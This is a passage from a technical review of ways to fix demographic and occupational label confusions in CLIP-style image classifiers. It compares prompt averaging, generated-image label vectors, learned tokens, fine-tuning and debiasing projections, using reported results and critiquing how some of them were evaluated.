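| Repair | Offset | Poor difference direction | Exact collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording or averaged prompts | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the new texts differ after cleaning |
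| Several text vectors per class | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the added texts differ |
| New thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Generated images (D3G) | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the images for the two labels differ |
| Label vectors learned from photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning both encoders | Yes | Yes | Only if the texts differ after cleaning |

Of these repairs, only fine-tuning can add information that the image vectors lack. The others make better use of what the image encoder already provides.

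### New label texts

Rewording the labels takes little work. It removes an exact collision whenever the new texts still differ after cleaning, as "a construction crane" and "a crane, a type of bird" do. Its effect on a near collision is hard to predict, because new words change both the meaningful and accidental parts of the difference vector. The user therefore has to measure each group's recall for every wording, and should choose the wording on one set of photographs and test it on another.

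Averaging each label's vectors over several prompt templates is more systematic. Apart from a final rescaling, the difference between two averaged label vectors is the average of their differences under each template. If the accidental parts of those differences are unrelated from one template to the next, averaging 16 templates shrinks them to about a quarter of their length. Accidental differences caused by the label words themselves, such as one job title being rare, are the same in every template and don't shrink. If the label words are identical, every difference is zero, so averaging can't separate the labels.

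The templates also have to suit the images. When Shao and colleagues averaged templates written for many datasets, including satellite photographs, average recall on the ten worst ImageNet classes was 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for the templates written for ImageNet.

A repair based on the Class-wise Matching Margin adds descriptions only for the worst classes. It first uses the classifier's predictions and the margin to find the 10% of classes that seem most confused with others. GPT-3 then describes what those classes look like, and an image's average similarity to the descriptions replaces its similarity to the class name. Finally, the method drops the lower-scoring half of the templates and weights the rest by their margins.

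This raised average recall on the ten worst ImageNet classes to 5.2%, from 0% with bare class names and 3.2% with the template "A photo of a {label}." With 50 test images per class, the gain over that template is 10 images out of 500. The descriptions account for most of the gain over averaging, since the weighted templates alone reached only 1.6%. Describing every class raised recall to only 2.6%. Shao and colleagues suggest that the better classes then improve too, so images from the worst classes are still assigned to them.

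Adding visual descriptions to class labels works better for insects than for people. A language model can list the markings of a butterfly, but a list of how members of a racial group look would consist largely of stereotypes, and the classifier would give higher scores to people who match them.

### Several vectors for one class

A single vector works best for a class whose members look alike. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears, 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed pears. Averaging in the vector for a text about puréed pears hardly helps, because the average stays close to the vector for a typical pear.

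Their method keeps the texts separate. A language model lists kinds, states, backgrounds and other attributes for each class, often producing hundreds of texts. The score for a class is the image's average similarity to the 16 texts for that class that best match the image. An image of a puréed pear can score highly for "pear" because the texts about whole pears can be left out of the average. The boundary between two classes can also bend, which is impossible with one vector per label, so this method could in principle separate groups that a linear probe can't.

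Moayeri and colleagues tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.7% overall, from 34.8% to 37.2% for the income group with the worst results, and from 11.0% to 15.1% for the worst fifth of subgroups. Using fewer than 16 texts can help the worst classes further, but using too few lowers overall accuracy, because one misleading text is then enough to put an image in the wrong class.

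The added texts can also overlap, and a text that two classes share can't help to separate them. For a task that included apes and monkeys, the language model listed "gibbon" under both.

None of these tests used demographic or occupational labels, but the method could work for doctors and nurses. If the doctor class used the texts "male doctor" and "female doctor", and the nurse class did the same, the model would mostly be choosing between "female doctor" and "female nurse" for a picture of a woman. The vectors for those two texts may differ less by gender than the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse" do. Hickmon's results give a faint hint of this. Adding gender to the job texts raised plain CLIP's accuracy on IdenProf from 95.14% to 96.52%, a gain of 17 pictures, though IdenProf has no nurse label.

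### New thresholds

New thresholds remove only an offset, as they did for the eye regions in the Adience study, but they are also a good baseline for other repairs. A new prompt may raise accuracy only by shifting the offset, in which case a new threshold would have achieved the same gain more predictably. A tester can check this by refitting the thresholds before and after the repair and comparing the two results. Any remaining gain must come from a better direction. None of the evaluations of text repairs above made this comparison.

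### D3G: adding generated images

D3G leaves CLIP unchanged and adds pictures to the label vectors. It works in five steps:

1. For each class, write prompts that add demographic details. For the class "doctor", these might be "a photo of a white doctor", "a photo of a black doctor" and so on.
2. Generate pictures from the prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. The standard version makes one picture per prompt, and a larger version makes five.
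3. Run the pictures through CLIP's image encoder and average their vectors for each class.
4. Combine this average with the text vector. With t for the text vector, g for the average image vector and w for a weight between 0 and 1, the new label vector is w·t + (1 − w)·g.
5. Give each test image the label whose combined vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

The pictures should help if they show visual features that the text vector represents poorly. For occupations, a balanced set of pictures, such as one with equal numbers of male and female doctors, could also weaken a gender stereotype in the text.

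Hickmon tested D3G on seven race labels with four kinds of text.

| What the texts name | Plain CLIP | D3G, one picture per prompt | D3G, five pictures per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 28.20% | 31.85% | 32.33% |
| Race and gender | 28.61% | 32.90% | 33.55% |
| Race and age | 25.69% | 30.96% | 32.25% |
| Race and profession | 44.65% | 45.38% | 45.46% |

With texts that name only race, the standard version labels 45 more of the inferred 1,234 pictures correctly, and the larger version labels 51 more. Accuracy is still low, since the best result without professions is 33.55%, or 414 correct pictures, one fewer than if everybody were labelled "White".

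Recall for White people was 8.9% with one picture per prompt and 9.4% with five. Hickmon found this surprising and suggests that diverse pictures can also move a label vector away from the correct position. The extra pictures mostly shifted errors between groups. Based on the inferred group sizes, the five-picture version recognised 32 more East Asian people than the one-picture version, but 22 fewer Middle Eastern and 6 fewer Black people. This looks more like a shift in the offsets than a clearer distinction between the groups, but Hickmon didn't refit the thresholds to check.

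#### How Hickmon chose the weights

Hickmon tried every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the best one for each row and version. All the published results come from IdenProf's test images, and the paper mentions no separate set for choosing the weights, so Hickmon apparently chose them on the same images used to report accuracy.

Choosing the weights on the test images favours D3G. A weight of 1 gives plain CLIP, so the best of the 101 weights can never do worse than plain CLIP on those images, even if the generated pictures are useless. For occupations, the gains range from 0 to 11 pictures, and the choice of weights could explain all of them. The race gains are larger, and the chosen text weights were between 0.67 and 0.69 for all the texts without professions. Luck is less likely to produce that pattern, but the true gains are probably somewhat smaller than the published ones.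 A repeat test could choose the weights on the 9,000 of IdenProf's 11,000 images that aren't in the test set.

#### Does D3G fail when two groups share a point?

Hickmon writes that the technique will fail if the model places two demographics at the same point in the embedding space. For text vectors, this is wrong. If labels A and B have the same text vector t, their combined vectors are w·t + (1 − w)·g_A and w·t + (1 − w)·g_B, and the difference between them is

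(1 − w)(g_A − g_B).

This is zero only if w is 1 or the average image vectors are the same. Otherwise the generated pictures separate the labels even though the text does not, so D3G can repair a collision that plain CLIP cannot resolve. Hickmon's claim is correct if the image encoder also places both groups at the same point, because then the two groups have the same vectors in both the generated pictures and the test images.

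The generator can still fail in a similar way, because Stable Diffusion XL encodes its prompts with CLIP-type text encoders. If two labels become identical during cleaning, as "Polish" and "polish" do, the generator receives the same input for both. The two sets of pictures then differ only by chance, and D3G would separate the labels along a random direction. When the texts differ but their final vectors nearly collide, D3G is more likely to work, because the generator also uses the encoders' output for individual tokens. Even then, the pictures may look alike, as they tended to in the tests by Tong and colleagues.

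Hickmon warns that generated pictures contain their own stereotypes and that D3G can increase bias as well as reduce it. Real photographs of each group would avoid the generator's stereotypes, but someone would have to collect and label them.

### Learning a label vector from a few photographs

A user with a few labelled photographs of a class can learn a new token to replace the words of its label. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) uses a prompt such as "a photo of *", where the star is the new token. It trains only that token's embedding, using three to five photographs of the class, and keeps both encoders fixed.

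The paper's main example shows how a repair can create a collision. CLIP's recall for anarsa, an Indian sweet, was 0%. Adjusting the token for anarsa to make its text vector as similar as possible to the photographs of the sweet raised recall to 100%. After the same adjustment was made for malapua, another round, golden-brown sweet, recall for anarsa fell to 30%, and the two text vectors almost overlapped on a two-dimensional map.

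This happens because the vector of length 1 with the highest average similarity to a set of photographs points in the direction of their average. Each sweet's vector therefore moves towards the average picture of that sweet, without reference to the other sweet. If the pictures of the two sweets share most of their features, so do the vectors. How close the vectors were is uncertain, because the paper gives no cosine between them and a map of this kind distorts distances.

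LiteEmbed adds two terms to prevent this. A language model suggests broad categories for the new class, such as "dessert", and other classes that look similar. The method then finds the directions in which the text vectors for all these words vary most. It treats those directions as coarse differences and the remaining ones as fine differences. One term keeps the new vector close to the broad categories along the coarse directions, and the other pushes it away from the similar-looking classes along the fine directions.

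The table gives the results for 80 Indian dishes with a CLIP ViT-B/16 model.

| Method | Accuracy | Average cosine of images with their correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 39.1% | 0.28 |
| Similarity to the photographs only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| With the coarse term | 52.6% | 0.48 |
| With the coarse and fine terms | 69.1% | 0.39 |

Among the three trained versions, accuracy rose as similarity to the correct label fell. Accuracy depends on how far the correct label's score exceeds the others, and the last version had a wider margin but lower similarity. Across eight datasets with four photographs per class, average accuracy rose from 23.2% to 58.7%, compared with 44.0% for CoOp, the best competing method.

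The datasets cover dishes, celebrities, game characters, outfits, television series and landmarks, but no demographic groups or occupations. Four photographs may be enough for a dish, but they are unlikely to represent a race or an age band, whose members differ in almost every other way. The learned vector could easily encode the lighting or clothing in those few pictures. A user would need far more photographs for such groups, and could then train a linear probe instead.

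### Fine-tuning on captions that name the groups

If CLIP confuses demographic labels because web captions seldom mention race or age, training on captions that do should help. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* describes an experiment that almost tests this. The researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model on 11,000 FairFace pictures, using a fixed caption template that states each person's age, race and gender. There are 126 possible captions, one for each combination.

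FairCLIP adds a fairness term to the ordinary contrastive loss. This term penalises differences between one group and the whole batch in how similar images are to their own captions. It doesn't compare an image with another group's label, so it doesn't directly push apart label vectors that are too close.

The fairness term made hardly any difference. The AUC for gender was 98.12% without it, and 98.15% and 98.17% in two versions with it. The large gaps between age groups also remained. (The AUC of 99.8% for White faces mentioned earlier comes from the paper's text; its table has 98.8%.)

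The published FairFace results don't include the model before fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the captions themselves helped. The researchers tested only gender, which CLIP already classified well. The captions named race and age, the labels most likely to benefit, but neither was tested. Running the original and fine-tuned models on the seven race labels would fill this gap with little effort.

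The same study gives reason for caution about fairness methods in general. FairCLIP's developers had reported that it improved both accuracy and fairness in detecting glaucoma from eye scans. In the repeat tests, the fairness term made the groups' similarity scores much more alike, as intended, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or fairness. The original code also appeared to use the test set to select the best model, a problem similar to the one with D3G's weights.

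### Models that write their answers

A user could also replace the CLIP-style classifier with a generative vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in writing. Such a model has no fixed label vectors to collide. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* reports a test from September 2026 in which nine of these models chose among the seven FairFace race labels. The researchers used about 2,000 faces, with equal numbers for each combination of race and gender, and cropped each picture both tightly and loosely. The table gives results for four of the models.

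| Model | All groups, tight crop | All groups, loose crop | Southeast Asian recall, tight crop | Southeast Asian recall, loose crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.5% | 59.6% | 8.5% | 19.7% |
| LaViDa-Dream | 41.0% | 49.0% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.9% | 68.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.8% | 69.3% | 19.4% | 41.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 and LaViDa-Dream labelled 73% and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian when the images were tightly cropped. They correctly labelled 98.9% and 97.5% of East Asian faces, so the errors went mostly one way, as they do with an offset in a CLIP-style classifier.

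Disagreement among the people who labelled FairFace probably contributes to these errors, but it can't explain why models given the same images make different errors. LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA share an image encoder and a training procedure but have different language models. LaViDa-LLaDA labelled only 42% of the Southeast Asian faces as East Asian and another 32% as Indian. The language side can evidently bias a model toward one group's label even without label vectors.

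Switching to a generative model therefore doesn't fix the problem by itself, though choosing a good one helps. The four models in the table date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test included no CLIP-style classifier, so it doesn't show which type is more accurate. Loose crops helped most models, but they added information from hair, clothes and background as well as the face, and a model that relies on the background may fail on pictures taken in other places.

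### Merging groups on purpose

Some methods try to bring the vectors for different groups together to stop a classifier from using gender or race where it shouldn't, such as when it chooses between "doctor" and "nurse".

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tested three such methods. One of them, Bias Prompts, puts the text vectors for group terms, such as "male" and "female", into the columns of a matrix A. It then multiplies every label vector by

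P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The second term subtracts whatever part of the label vector lies along the columns of A. A further adjustment encourages pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" to end up with the same vector.

In the earlier invented example of doctors and nurses, removing the gender part changes female doctors' score from −0.002 to +0.004 and male nurses' score from +0.002 to −0.004, so both groups get the right label.

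The same step ruins a classifier that sorts people by gender, because multiplying P by any column of A gives zero. If A contains the vectors for "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", both labels become the zero vector and every image gets the same score for each. If the labels are worded slightly differently, a small remainder is left, but it is mostly the accidental part of the difference between them. The image vectors still separate men from women, but the classifier can no longer use that separation.

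Whether merged vectors are preferable depends on the task. Someone who sorts photographs by occupation doesn't want a woman's gender to count as evidence that she is a nurse, so merged vectors suit that task better. Someone who checks whether an image generator draws enough female doctors needs vectors that distinguish them from male doctors, and so does a search engine that receives the query "female doctor". Even for classifying occupations, merging can reduce accuracy if gender had been a useful clue, as happened with nurses when Yasser and colleagues removed four attention heads.

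#### What the three methods did to bias scores

Al Sahili and colleagues measured how often models gave crime-related labels to FairFace portraits. Their skew score is the relative gap between two groups' labeling rates. If 12% of one group's portraits and 8% of another's receive the label, the skew is 0.5. For race, they average the score over all pairs of groups.

| Model and method | Gender skew | Race skew | Faces with a crime-related label |
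|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, unchanged | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Bias Prompts | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, unchanged | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Bias Prompts | 1.09 | 0.98 | 30% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, unchanged | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, Bias Prompts | 0.47 | 1.75 | 14% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, Prompt Array | 0.71 | 1.51 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, SANER | 0.21 | 1.49 | 10% |

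Bias Prompts nearly eliminated the gender skew in the smaller CLIP model, but the share of faces given a crime-related label more than tripled. In the larger model, it reduced the race skew and increased the gender skew. Bias Prompts made crime-related labels more common in all three models, although Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that debiasing reduces harm without eliminating it. A lower skew alone is therefore poor evidence of a better classifier. The study didn't test whether the models could still tell the groups apart.

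#### Which methods keep named groups apart

*SANER* changes only the vectors of texts that don't mention a demographic group. "A photo of a doctor" gets a new vector, while "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor" keep their old ones and stay distinct. During training, the method replaces words such as "woman" with "person" and passes the resulting text vector z through a small layer r, giving z + r(z). The layer learns to make this new vector equally distant from the vectors of the female and male versions of the text, which removes its gender part along the line between them.

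Prompt Array lets the user choose which labels to change. It learns a few extra tokens that go in front of a text, and trains them so that a second model can't guess a person's demographic group from the similarity scores. Labels without the extra tokens keep their original vectors, so the user should add the tokens to "doctor" and "nurse" but not to "man" and "woman".

*BendVLM* (2024) also starts from texts that name no gender. It uses a language model to rewrite a search query such as "an image of a carpenter" in a male and a female version, which gives it a gender direction for that query. Bias Prompts, as Al Sahili and colleagues used it, changes every label, including those that name a group.

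A user of Bias Prompts can still classify images by group as well as by occupation. The method changes only text vectors, so the user can keep the original vectors for group labels, use the merged ones for occupations, and compare both with the same stored image vectors. This is harder with methods that also remove information from the image vectors. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) examined one that drops the dimensions of CLIP's vectors most closely related to gender. The shortened vectors did worse on several tasks unrelated to gender, and a user who later needed to sort the images by gender would have to go back to the full vectors.
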